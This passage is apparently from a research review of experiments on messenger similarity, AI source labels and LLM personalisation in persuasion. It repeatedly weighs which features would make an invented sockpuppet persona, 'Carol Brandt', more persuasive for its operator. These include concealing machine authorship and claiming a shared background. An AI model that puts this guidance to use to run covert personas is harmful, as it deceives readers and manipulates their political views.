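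Similarity also seems to help social media influencers. Han and Balabanis (2023), in *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact*, pooled 250 effects from 53 articles and found that homophily, the field's word for similarity, had moderate effects on purchase intentions and engagement. Ismagilova, Slade and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour*, combined 20 papers on online recommendations and linked homophily to how credible and useful people found the recommendations. But homophily here usually means a follower's sense of sharing someone's values and beliefs. Followers who already trust an influencer will tend to report having a lot in common with them, so the trust may well come first. The result is also weak evidence on whether sharing an age bracket helps.

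Readers may respond more to characters who resemble them. Huang, Fung and Sun (2024), in *The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters*, pooled 39 studies with 11,077 participants. Similarity increased identification, the feeling of merging with a character, by 0.19 SD (interval 0.10 to 0.28). An earlier review had only six effects from four studies, all for demographic similarity. With three unusually influential results excluded from the 2024 analysis, objective similarity increased identification by 0.11 SD and psychological similarity by 0.28 SD. The difference fell just short of significance.

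Identifying with a messenger is also only a step toward being persuaded. If a one-SD increase in identification moved a reader's opinion by 0.3 SD, which is a generous assumption, an objective match would move it by about 0.03 SD. Detecting an effect that small takes about 35,000 people.

### Eight experiments with conversations

*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test with real speakers. They looked for experiments in which two people talked in person or by video, the conversation had a political purpose, the researchers knew both people's demographics, and the pairing was random or nearly random. They found eight, with 6,139 participants in total.

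In six of the eight experiments, trained canvassers went door to door to talk about transgender rights, immigration or abortion, and the organisers assigned canvassers to voters at random. In the other two, untrained Democrats and Republicans talked on video calls. The researchers paired those participants as they arrived online, so differences of a few seconds in arrival time determined who talked to whom.

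Canvassers also visited the control groups in the canvassing experiments, but did not have the persuasive conversation with them. Broockman and colleagues could therefore estimate how much the conversation changed attitudes among voters who shared a trait such as race with their canvasser, then subtract its effect among the other voters. This cancels out any tendency to give friendlier survey answers after meeting someone like oneself. The table shows the extra effect of each match, with approximate intervals calculated from the standard errors.

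| Canvasser and voter share | Extra effect (SD) | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.007 | 0.028 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| Gender | −0.011 | 0.030 | −0.07 to 0.05 |
| Age (within 15 years) | 0.022 | 0.054 | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Race and gender | −0.035 | 0.047 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Race and age | 0.066 | 0.058 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| Gender and age | 0.046 | 0.078 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
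| All three | 0.106 | 0.086 | −0.06 to 0.27 |

The conversations changed attitudes by about 0.10 SD, so a race match added practically nothing to them. Broockman and colleagues surveyed a small group of academics and campaign practitioners, and 80 per cent of the 31 who replied had expected a canvasser of the voter's own race to be more persuasive.

Broockman and colleagues also calculated how large a match effect would have to be to make matching worthwhile for a campaign. An ordinary visit costs about $3. They estimated that sending only matched canvassers would at least double that, because canvassers would walk past more doors and organisers would have to recruit and train people for particular neighbourhoods. Matching would then have to double the effect of a visit, adding 0.10 SD, to pay for itself. The data rule out a gain of that size for race and for gender.

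The threshold doesn't apply to synthetic personas, since matching them to their audience costs almost nothing. A gain of 0.05 SD, half the effect of an ordinary visit, would be well worth having for their operators, and the experiments can't rule out a gain of that size from matching by race.

The experiments provide the least evidence about the case most like Carol, who shares her readers' race, gender and age. Only 5 per cent of pairs matched on all three. The estimated gain for these pairs, 0.106 SD, would double the effect of a visit, but the interval includes zero. When Broockman and colleagues compared only people at the same site, the estimate fell to 0.067 and its standard error rose to 0.112. They also found that the spread of all their estimates was about what chance would produce if no match had any effect.

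The race result mostly concerns white voters. In five of the six canvassing experiments, between 79 and 99 per cent of participants were white. The estimate for voters of colour was −0.013 SD, with a standard error of 0.087, so the true value could be a worthwhile gain or a loss.

The video calls reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.33 SD, and no demographic match significantly changed that effect. But these experiments are too small to support firm conclusions. For example, the standard error for a race match was 0.173.

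All eight experiments took place in the United States and covered social issues and party hostility, not candidates. The topic was seldom closely related to the trait the speakers shared. A gender match might matter on abortion, for example, but the only experiment on that topic had 680 participants, far too few to detect a modest difference.

Broockman and colleagues explain the null results with dual-process theory, arguing that a conversation demands effort. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they had no comparable experiment in which people paid less attention.

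### Black doctors and Black men in Oakland

*Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019) reports the strongest result in favour of matching. The researchers recruited Black men in and around Oakland, California, mostly in barbershops, and offered them a free health check at a clinic they ran on 11 Saturdays. A computer at the clinic randomly assigned 637 men to one of six Black or eight non-Black doctors, all male.

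In a private room, a tablet first showed each man his doctor's name and photograph and asked which tests he wanted. He then met the doctor, who encouraged him to have all of them, and he could change his choices. The percentages below are for men who saw non-Black doctors, and the last two columns give the difference in percentage points for men who saw Black doctors.

| Service | Chose it after meeting a non-Black doctor | Difference after the photograph | Difference after the meeting |
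|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 72% | +2.5 | +10.7 |
| Body mass index | 60% | +2.3 | +16.1 |
| Diabetes test | 42% | +5.0 | +20.4 |
| Cholesterol test | 36% | +1.0 | +25.6 |
| Flu shot (no payment) | 18% | −0.9 | +10.0 |

None of the differences was significant after the men saw their doctor's photograph. After the meeting, the share of the four screening tests that men chose was 18 percentage points higher if they had a Black doctor. The researchers also randomly offered some men money for the flu shot. A $5 offer raised vaccination by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 for having a Black doctor.

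The study had only 14 doctors, so a few unusually persuasive ones could have produced the result. Alsan and colleagues checked this by relabelling the doctors in all 3,003 possible ways that make six of them "Black" and counting how often the gap was as large as the real one. This happened in 1.7 per cent of the relabellings for the three services that involve a needle or a finger prick, taken together, and in 25 per cent for blood pressure, where the evidence is therefore weak.

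The Black doctors might also have been better doctors for patients of any race. They had similar experience to the other doctors and scored similarly on medical questions, but the crossed design from the previous section would have been a better test, because the same doctors would also have seen patients who were not Black. The clinic saw only 12 such patients. They were 20 percentage points less likely to choose the invasive tests when their doctor was Black, which fits a match effect, but 12 patients are weak evidence.

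The 18 points include the effect of anything doctors and patients said differently because they shared a race, so they are still not a match effect in the strict sense. The researchers gave the doctors no script, fearing that one would make them sound less genuine. Men with Black doctors seem to have talked more about other health problems, and their doctors were more likely to write notes about them, though both estimates are imprecise. One man wrote on his feedback form that his Black doctor had talked him out of conspiracy theories about the flu shot.

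None of this showed in the patients' ratings. Men gave both groups of doctors about 4.8 out of 5, and 99 per cent said they would recommend their doctor to a friend.

### Matched messengers during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers tested matching with recorded messages, which are closer to what a persona does. For *Comparison of Knowledge and Information-Seeking Behavior After General COVID-19 Public Health Messages*, Alsan, Stanford and colleagues recruited 14,267 Black and Latinx adults online in May 2020. According to J-PAL's *General and Tailored Covid-19 Health Messaging to Minorities in the United States*, some participants received videos from doctors, and the researchers further randomized whether the doctor's race or ethnicity matched the participant's and whether the message acknowledged past injustice.

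The review *Interventions employed to address vaccine hesitancy among Black populations* reports that Black participants looked for slightly more information after hearing from a Black doctor. This effect is much smaller than the one in Oakland, where the men could talk to someone in person. Looking for information is also a much smaller commitment than having a blood test.

*The Effect of Racial Concordance on Patient Trust in Online Videos* reports a randomised trial of prostate cancer videos in which Black adults trusted the information more when a Black speaker presented it. Both Black and white adults trusted doctors more than patients. The trial measured trust, and people can trust a video without acting on it.

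In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand* (2024), Alsan and Eichmeyer varied who promoted vaccination to Black and white men without a college education. Lay people who resembled the audience did best, especially with the men least willing to be vaccinated. Eichmeyer adds, in the American Economic Association's *Improving vaccine messaging* (2024), that experts of the viewer's race can work for some viewers. The experiment compared matched lay people with people presented as doctors, so it doesn't show how much a match adds when expertise stays the same. It does suggest that a retired bus driver may be a better persona than a transport engineer for readers who distrust officials.

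Swapping one messenger's photograph for another's often changes more than race. In *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a Black respondent might see a picture of Anthony Fauci, who is white, or of Kizzy Corbett, who is Black and helped develop a COVID-19 vaccine. They also differ in fame, age, gender and role in developing the vaccine, any of which could affect how people respond.

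### Getting people to vote

Some people who try to raise turnout, for example among Latino voters, also favor ethnic matching. In their handbook *Get Out the Vote* (2019), the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber write that canvassers who match voters' ethnic profile "tend to have more success". Broockman and colleagues quote the line as an example of speculation that researchers had not yet properly tested.

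A matched canvasser could succeed without being more persuasive, because turnout work depends heavily on getting a conversation at all. Broockman and colleagues had records of which doors were answered for parts of two experiments. People were 2 percentage points more likely to open the door to a canvasser of their own race (standard error 1.2), so the difference may be chance. If it is real and one door in four normally opens, matching would yield 8 per cent more conversations.

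Language also complicates the comparison. A Latino canvasser who speaks Spanish can explain the ballot to voters who don't follow English well, which would help even if those voters didn't care about ethnicity. To separate the effect of language from that of ethnicity, an experiment would need Spanish-speaking canvassers who are not Latino.

### What might reconcile the results

Chance can't explain the whole gap between the Oakland and canvassing results. Oakland's increase of 26 points from a base of 36 per cent is about half an SD. Even among voters of colour, for whom the canvassing data are thin, the upper end of the interval for the effect of a race match is about 0.16 SD. Some difference between the settings must therefore matter. The studies suggest several possibilities, but none of the researchers randomly varied both the match and one of these differences.

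Trust is the most promising explanation for why matching seems to matter more in medicine than in canvassing. A man who agrees to a finger prick relies on the doctor's good faith, whereas a voter who listens to a canvasser risks only a few minutes. In the Oakland experiment, non-Black doctors persuaded more men to have their blood pressure and body mass index measured, but on average they made no difference to take-up of the invasive tests. Black doctors increased take-up of both kinds of test, especially those that drew blood. Fifty men said they would not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them. After meeting a Black doctor, they were 14 percentage points more likely to take the invasive tests than the men who trusted doctors completely. Alsan and Eichmeyer's result for the least willing men is also consistent with this explanation.

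There is evidence against this explanation too. The Oakland study's broader measure of medical mistrust showed only a weak tendency in the same direction, which could easily be due to chance. And HIV counselling surely requires trust, yet demographic matches predicted nothing in Project RESPECT.

Whether the shared trait is relevant to the subject could explain some of the rest. The US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in its study at Tuskegee, Alabama, and one of the Oakland patients refused a flu shot because he feared "being experimented on", so race had an obvious bearing on whether to trust a doctor. Sharing the doctor's age or level of education made no detectable difference, although the researchers had not randomised either trait. The HIV review contains a similar hint. Sex workers increased their condom use by 0.62 SD when the educator was likely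 to be a sex worker too, and by 0.13 SD otherwise. These figures have the same weakness as the rest of that review, but the gap is larger than for any of the demographic matches. Alaskan women at risk of HIV told researchers that they didn't need an outreach worker of their own race or age, but wanted somebody pleasant with similar life experiences.

If persuasion depends on the messenger's relevance to the issue, Carol's thirty years of driving a bus should help her more than her age, 61, because the vote is about buses. Some of that help could come from her apparent expertise.

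Similarity may help with argument as well as advice. Patients can't easily check what a doctor tells them, so they need to decide whom to believe, while a voter can weigh a canvasser's reasons. But the Oakland doctors also seem to have argued a good deal, and a frequent phrase in their notes was "initially refused but agreed after counseling". If patients had simply lacked information, the less educated men should have responded most to a Black doctor, and they did not. A shared background may instead have made the argument easier to have.

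The studies also measured different outcomes. The Oakland experiment measured what men did within the hour, while the doctor was still there, when it is harder to say no than in a survey. The canvassing studies measured attitudes by survey after the visitor had gone. Part of the Oakland effect might therefore be men's willingness to go along with a particular doctor, which an on-screen persona could not easily produce. But matching doesn't reliably change behaviour either, as the infection figures from Project RESPECT show.

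The photograph result is the most awkward for persona designers. The Oakland men saw their doctor's face on the tablet several times before deciding, and this didn't affect what they chose. The tablet carried no persuasive argument, so a matched face might still help alongside one. But the gain appeared only after a live conversation with somebody who actually shared the patient's background. A persona's operator can supply the face and claim the background, but would also have to hold a convincing conversation.

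## Experiments with artificial speakers whose identity is varied

Researchers can change an artificial speaker's face or dialect while keeping the message the same, but in several experiments the wording changes along with the identity. Most of the experiments also measure how much people liked or trusted the speaker, not whether their opinions changed.

### Faces blended with the viewer's own

Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, used software to blend photographs of political candidates with those of more than 1,000 American voters, so that each voter saw a version that subtly resembled them. The voters did not know about the blending. The researchers ran three studies over three years. According to Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*, one used Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, another George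 Bush and John Kerry, and the last eight possible candidates for 2008, some famous and some not. Bailenson and colleagues concluded that facial similarity partly determines voters' choices even in high-profile elections, but Good Authority's commentary took the same results to show that a candidate's looks have only limited influence.

Morphing changes only the picture, so these studies isolate the effect of resemblance well. But they measured how voters evaluated the candidate in the picture. For the face of Carol Brandt, the invented retired bus driver, to add to persuasion, it has to change what people think about school buses, not just what they think of her.

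The National Communication Association's *Are People More Easily Persuaded by Those Whose Faces Resemble Their Own?* describes an experiment by Adam Richards and Dale Hample. They photographed 94 students on a pretext and, several weeks later, emailed them a survey that was supposedly about a public-speaking course. The students read a speech on campus parking next to a photograph of its supposed author, whose face contained part of either the student's own face or another participant's. The speech either stressed what the speaker stood to gain or did not. The students then gave their views on parking and on the speaker.

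The self-interested speech left people with less favourable attitudes than the other speech did when the face was a stranger's, but not when it resembled the reader's. Students responded this way even if they could not detect the resemblance. Richards and Hample suggest that people who sense that a speaker is related to them feel that what benefits the speaker benefits them too.

The design is good because each version of the speech stayed the same while the face changed, but 94 people are very few for testing its claim that resemblance matters more for one speech than for the other. The standard error of that difference is about 0.41 SD, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 SD, nearly three times the usual effect of a credible source. The result also looks less convincing given *Survival of the Persuasible*, a dissertation supervised by Hample that seems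 to contain the same experiment. The dissertation reports four experiments on facial symmetry, masculine or feminine features, voice pitch and facial similarity, the last with 100 participants. Support for the predicted pattern was weak, and the significant results were not consistent across experiments.

Even if the result is right, it has limited use for someone running a persona. The resemblance protected a speaker who openly had something to gain, whereas an operator invents Carol so that readers won't think about who stands to gain. Morphing also needs a photograph of each reader and a separate face for each. That is feasible in private messages but not in a Facebook group, where everybody sees the same Carol.

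### Avatars of the viewer's gender or ethnicity

Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *Demographics do not matter?*, tested personas in AI-generated videos. They use "persona" in the product-design sense of a fictional customer who helps a design team imagine its users, and they told participants that the people in the videos were not real. The participants were 64 professional designers from the United States, India, South Korea and Mexico. Each watched two videos, each of a person in their mid-thirties who wanted to stop shopping on impulse, then sketched a digital tool that might help. One persona came from the designer's own ethnic group and the other was white, except that white designers saw a white persona and an Indian one. The persona's gender varied at random.

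Sharing the persona's ethnicity, gender or both had no significant relationship with any of the designers' ratings, which included similarity, trust, empathy and realism. Trust came closest to significance and tended to be lower when ethnicity matched. The analysis doesn't show how large an undetected effect could be, because Kaate and colleagues used the ratings to predict whether designer and persona matched, rather than the reverse, so their coefficients are not in rating points. A modest effect would also have been hard to find with only 64 people.

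The message also varied slightly, because the Korean and Mexican designers heard the matching persona in Korean or Spanish and the white one in English. One Korean woman wrote that the Korean version sounded more like a machine reading aloud. The study measured identification rather than persuasion, since the personas weren't arguing for anything.

The designers' comments are perhaps more useful than the ratings. An Indian man objected that a single woman of 34 was "very rare in India", where most women of that age are married. An American woman who watched an Indian persona found her accent and story convincing. People from a persona's own group know what its members are like, so a matched persona is shown to the audience most able to notice its mistakes.

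In *Skin-Deep Bias*, a paper on AI job interviewers, about 215 people met an avatar that was Black or white and male or female. Around 95 per cent perceived its race and sex as intended. The avatar's race affected how willing people were to be interviewed by an AI again, but it explained only 2.6 per cent of the variance, equivalent to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. This comparison ignores whether the avatar matched the participant, so it measures a speaker's general advantage, not the effect of matching.

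Stating an artificial speaker's gender in text may have less effect than showing it. An experiment in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) gave 1,157 people a text-only AI manager that was female, male or of no stated gender. The manager then either picked the participant as best player or passed them over. Its gender made no significant difference to trust, perceived competence or any of the four other ratings, while whether it had picked the participant explained 6 per cent of the variance in trust. The experiment did not examine whether the manager's gender matched the participant's, and it did not involve any attempt to persuade participants.

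### A speaker with the same worry

The HIV-prevention review found the largest gap between similar and dissimilar educators when similarity meant shared experience of sex work, rather than age or ethnicity. The chatbot in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also relies on shared experience. It asks users about a career worry, then invents five people who have been through something similar, each with a background and a story of how they coped. The user picks one to talk to. These people can differ from the user in age or profession. A computer science student worried about their prospects might be offered a 26-year-old graduate who struggled to break into AI research.

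Oh and colleagues randomly assigned 210 Americans to this chatbot, to one with no persona, or to one that made brief, generic remarks about itself. They analysed 170 of the conversations, after excluding people who failed an attention check or strayed off the topic. On a seven-point scale, users rated the persona's relevance to them at 5.75, compared with 4.19 for the plain chatbot and 4.24 for the generic one. They rated their bond with the chatbot at 4.26, 2.89 and 3.25 respectively. The persona's gain in bonding is large, but it only moves the average from below the middle of the scale to just above it. Generic remarks such as "I've felt that too" had very little effect on either rating.

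Oh and colleagues' design does not isolate the contribution of the in-group persona, although they say it does. The persona also changed what the chatbot talked about, and users in the other two groups could not choose their partner, which Oh and colleagues admit may have inflated the ratings. A fairer comparison would give some users a persona invented for somebody else, as Richards and Hample did with faces. Oh and colleagues created such mismatched pairs, but used them only to check that a language model could tell them from matched ones.

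The study measured users' rapport with what they all knew to be a "virtual agent". It did not measure attitudes. When the persona had just told a personal story, users replied with something personal 62 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent after its other remarks. Another language model judged what counted as personal. With the generic chatbot, there was no such difference. A persona with a plausible past may therefore be a good way for an operator to learn what readers worry about, even if it turns out not to be a good way to change their minds.

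### A speaker who agrees, or has the same temperament

People can like one speaker more but be persuaded more by another. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK talk for three to five minutes with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 about one of five proposals, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal, in either an extroverted or an introverted manner.

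Eder and colleagues found that people rated an assistant that agreed with them as more competent, warm, trustworthy and persuasive. The correlation between agreement and trust was between 0.24 and 0.29. But people's opinions, measured before and after the conversation, moved further towards the assistant's when it disagreed with them.

How much further they moved is less certain. People who start with a strong opinion tend to give a slightly milder answer the second time, whatever happens in between, because any strong answer is partly due to chance. That drift looks like persuasion when the assistant disagreed and like resistance when it agreed. The study had no group that answered the questions twice without talking to the assistant, which would have shown how large the drift was. Eder and colleagues do rule out the explanation that people who already agreed had no room left to move, since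 only 3 per cent had reached the end of the scale.

Matching the assistant's temperament to the user's made no significant difference to persuasion. The extroverted and introverted assistants moved opinions almost equally, by 0.198 and 0.200 points. Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did, possibly because conversation between two reticent parties is difficult. Eder and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Peter Ruijten on restaurant rankings, in which dominant people preferred a dominant system and submissive people a submissive one, but matching had no effect on persuasion.

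The message varied in all of these experiments, because an assistant that takes the other side of a question has to make different arguments. A persona like Carol has a more basic problem, because she can't share her readers' opinion of the bus bond if she wants to change it. She could agree with them about everything else, such as potholes and the football coach, and disagree only about the buses, but Eder and colleagues did not test that.

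### A party's language without its name

In the largest experiment on style, Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4 to write in the language of a US political party and to pass as human. The experiment measured attitudes and used a crossed design, in which Democrats and Republicans both read texts in each party's style. The texts were about 187 words long, and each argued for or against one of three statements: that US elections are rigged, that deportation is a good answer to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. GPT-4 also wrote versions without a party role, and eight political consultants wrote others. The 4,955 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, were randomly assigned to nine groups, one of which read nothing. Participants in the other groups read one text on each issue, then answered four questions about it, and the researchers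 converted the answers to a 100-point scale.

The table shows how much, in points, persuasion changed when a text was written in the style of the reader's own party. A positive number always means the matched text persuaded more.

| The text argued that | Compared with the other party's style | Compared with no party style |
|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +4.26 | +2.55 |
| Elections are not rigged | −0.55 | −2.44 |
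| Deportations are a good solution | +1.21 | +1.48 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −1.41 | −1.06 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | +3.69 | −0.33 |
| Average | +1.14 | −0.02 |

Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the texts for and against each statement separately and found no significant overall benefit from matching in either half. Combining the halves gives matched texts an advantage of 1.14 points over texts in the other party's style, with an interval of roughly −0.4 to 2.7. Compared with texts in no party style, the gain is zero, with an interval of about ±1.5 points.

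If the 1.14 is real, the two averages suggest that using the wrong party's language makes a message less persuasive, but using the right party's language doesn't make it more persuasive than a plain one. This pattern is clearest for the text against vaccine mandates, where the matched version beat the mismatched one by 3.69 points but did no better than the plain one. The first charity experiment by Caffier and colleagues had the same pattern.

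The text claiming that elections are rigged is the exception. Matching also beat the plain version there, although that gain doesn't survive a correction for the number of tests. Democrats and Republicans can both believe that elections are rigged, but probably for different reasons, voter suppression for Democrats and fraudulent ballots for Republicans. If the matched texts used these different reasons, the gain came from the argument and not from a sense that the author was "one of us". This is plausible because GPT-4 was instructed to choose arguments that a member of the party would find persuasive, so the message varied along with the style.

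The experiment may also understate how persuasive a real persona could be. Participants were poor at telling which party GPT-4 was imitating, whereas nearly everybody recognised the race and sex of the avatars in *Skin-Deep Bias*. Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately banned party cues because earlier work had found them persuasive, and they point out that real influence operations are free to use them. They also expect larger effects on less polarised issues.

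### Dialect and slang

A style can be easy to recognise and still not help. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 users of queer slang in the United States. The participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of somebody's watch. For each question, they could accept a suggestion from what they believed was a language model or answer alone. One model's suggestions were in standard American English and the other's in the participant's own variety. The suggestions were prewritten, so their content stayed much the same across the two varieties.

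Basoah and colleagues expected people to rely more on a model that used their own dialect or slang. But speakers of African American English accepted more suggestions from the model that used standard English (by 0.12 SD), trusted it more (0.19 SD) and found it less frustrating (0.21 SD). Queer slang users showed no significant difference in reliance or trust between the two models. They felt more strongly that somebody was there when the model used slang (by 0.23 SD), but also found it more frustrating.

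The comments suggest several reasons. Some participants enjoyed it ("I enjoy being called diva!"), and a third of the codes that the researchers assigned to comments on the slang model were for positive emotions. Others called the slang exaggerated and said that nobody talks like that all the time. The researchers had produced it by asking GPT-4 to imitate drag performers such as RuPaul, which probably contributed to the exaggeration. Several Black participants thought that the model was mocking or stereotyping them, and one disliked the idea especially "if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". Some participants also considered the dialect improper English and concluded that the model was less intelligent.

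A persona would avoid only some of these complaints. A reader who believes that Carol is a neighbour has no reason to resent a programmer, so that objection would disappear unless somebody exposed her. The objections to overdone slang and to dialect in the wrong place would remain, because they concern the words themselves. A person who speaks a dialect at home may still expect a source of facts to use the standard language.

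The study is limited as evidence about persuasion for two reasons. Accepting a suggestion about a watch is a real choice, but it isn't a change of attitude. The statistics also leave out participants who didn't notice the intended dialect or slang (99 of the 498 speakers of African American English and 81 of the 487 queer slang users), so the results describe only people who recognised the imitation. Subtler imitation that readers barely notice might annoy them less, but would presumably also bring less benefit.

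### Hiding the machine

A persona also hides that a machine wrote the text, which could explain part of its persuasive effect, whatever its stated age or ethnicity. The simplest test is to show people the same text with different author labels.

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, ran an experiment of this kind with 199 people in the UK. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, which were about invented subjects, such as a stomach drug called Celunova, so that nobody had an existing opinion. Participants read a short dialogue in which one character showed another an argument, then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the second character was to be persuaded.

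| Label on the argument | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |

Carol is an average citizen, so the relevant comparison is between the second row and the last. The human label, a single phrase, added 12 to 15 points. That is a big effect, roughly half an SD or more, although the gap in politics narrowly missed significance.

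However, the participants were guessing how a fictional character called Robert would react. People may believe that AI labels sway others but not themselves, just as participants in *Party over policy* believed that political groups sway others but not themselves. Teigen and colleagues may have measured a widespread belief that other people discount AI, which doesn't help Carol's operator unless the belief is true. Using invented topics probably enlarges the effect too, because a source matters most to people without a prior attitude.

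When researchers measured participants' own attitudes, the label mattered much less. In the tuition experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was just as persuasive as one that said it was an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a paper whose title states its conclusion, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

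An AI label can be an advantage. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read an argument against their own position on a policy, such as a case against vaccination for people who favour it. Some believed that a person had written it and others that an AI had, though the text was the same. Those who thought it came from an AI were more receptive to it. In a later experiment, the AI label made people more willing to share such arguments and look for more information, and in another it made them less hostile to the other side. Tormala's explanation is that people assume an opponent is biased and trying to win, and assume that an AI is better informed and has no such aim. Openness and willingness to share are closer to attention than to changed opinions.

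This seems to contradict Teigen and colleagues, but the two studies used different kinds of human speaker. In Teigen and colleagues' study, the human was a citizen or a professional with no known allegiance, recommending a drug that nobody had heard of. Lu and colleagues' human was arguing against the reader on a contested issue, and readers probably saw that person as an opponent. Disguising an AI as an opponent would therefore work less well than not disguising it. Carol is meant to look like a member of the reader's own group who disagrees, rather than a stranger or an opponent. Testing the effect of that would require giving everyone the same text, labelled as coming from an AI, an unspecified person or a member of the reader's own group, and then measuring opinions. None of these studies did so.

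It also isn't clear how much disguise an AI-written text needs. Willer and colleagues, whose work Walsh also describes, found that messages by AI and by people were about equally persuasive when readers did not know who had written them. Readers credited the human texts with personal stories and the AI texts with logic and clear facts. A biography like Carol's can supply the personal stories that the AI texts lacked.

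Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to choose the likely author of the text they had read from eight options. Late in 2023, a little over 22 per cent of participants picked an AI language model, compared with 5 per cent in a similar study early that year. But 25 per cent of people who had read only texts by human consultants also picked the AI, and it was the most popular guess for both AI and human texts. People had become more suspicious without becoming better at detection, so readers may now take an unsigned post for AI writing whoever wrote it. A name, a photograph and a personal history like Carol's thirty years on a bus route might lower that suspicion as much for a real person as for an invented one.

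## Experiments that tailor the message instead of the speaker

People often cite experiments on AI "personalisation" or "microtargeting" as evidence that synthetic personas work. Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to decide what to say to them. In these experiments, a language model receives facts about the listener, such as age and party, and writes an argument to suit. The model doesn't claim an age or party itself, so the results can't show whether 61-year-old Carol Brandt would persuade older readers better than 23-year-old Tyler. They are relevant to her operator's choice of argument, such as property tax or batteries in the cold. People easily confuse the effect of the speaker with that of the argument because a persona campaign usually changes both together.

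### A ten-minute debate with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another participant. They drew the topics at random from 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides at random, so some people had to defend a position they rejected. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

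The table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with the other side.

| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | Human without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without data | Human without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | Human without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
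| GPT-4 with personal data | GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The first row is the main result. It compares people who debated GPT-4 when it had the data with people who debated a human who didn't. In pairs with one person from each group, when the two agreed with their opponents to different degrees, the one who had debated GPT-4 agreed more 64.4 per cent of the time.

That row changes both the kind of opponent and the use of personal data. Going by the central estimates, replacing the human with GPT-4 multiplied the odds by 1.22, and giving GPT-4 the data multiplied them by a further 1.49. Only the last row isolates the effect of the data, and its interval includes zero. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04) and wrote that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In their *Author Correction* (2026), they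 attributed the significant result to a calculation error, gave a P value of 0.07, and advised caution about crediting the advantage to personalisation alone.

The correction does not show that the data were useless. The last row compares 150 people with 150 others, and a study of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 SD or larger, unless it adjusts for earlier opinions to gain precision. By comparison, a canvasser's whole visit moved voters by about 0.10 SD. The interval ranges from a slight loss to more than double the odds.

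The human opponents were also fairly easy to beat. They were other participants who had a few minutes to prepare a case they might not believe, and they did no better when they had the personal data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found a nonsignificant average difference of 0.02 SD between AI and human persuaders.

Most debates made people more attached to the side the researchers had told them to argue, but debates with the personalised GPT-4 did not. Some of its lead may therefore come from keeping people from convincing themselves as they argue, which a reader scrolling past Carol's post is unlikely to do anyway.

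Little evidence suggests that GPT-4 won people over by seeming like them. It relied on logic and facts, while the human debaters appealed more to similarity and told more stories. On Salvi and colleagues' language measures, GPT-4 wrote much the same way with or without the data. About three-quarters of the people who debated it correctly guessed that it was an AI.

### Personal data beside other ways to persuade

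Personal data had a far smaller effect in the largest experiments on this question. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had tens of thousands of UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved participants' opinions 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers randomly varied the information the model had, its training and its instructions.

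| Change | Gain in points (95% interval where given) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Post-training commercial models to persuade | 0.63 |
| Using ten times the computing power to train the model | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Post-training open models to persuade | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

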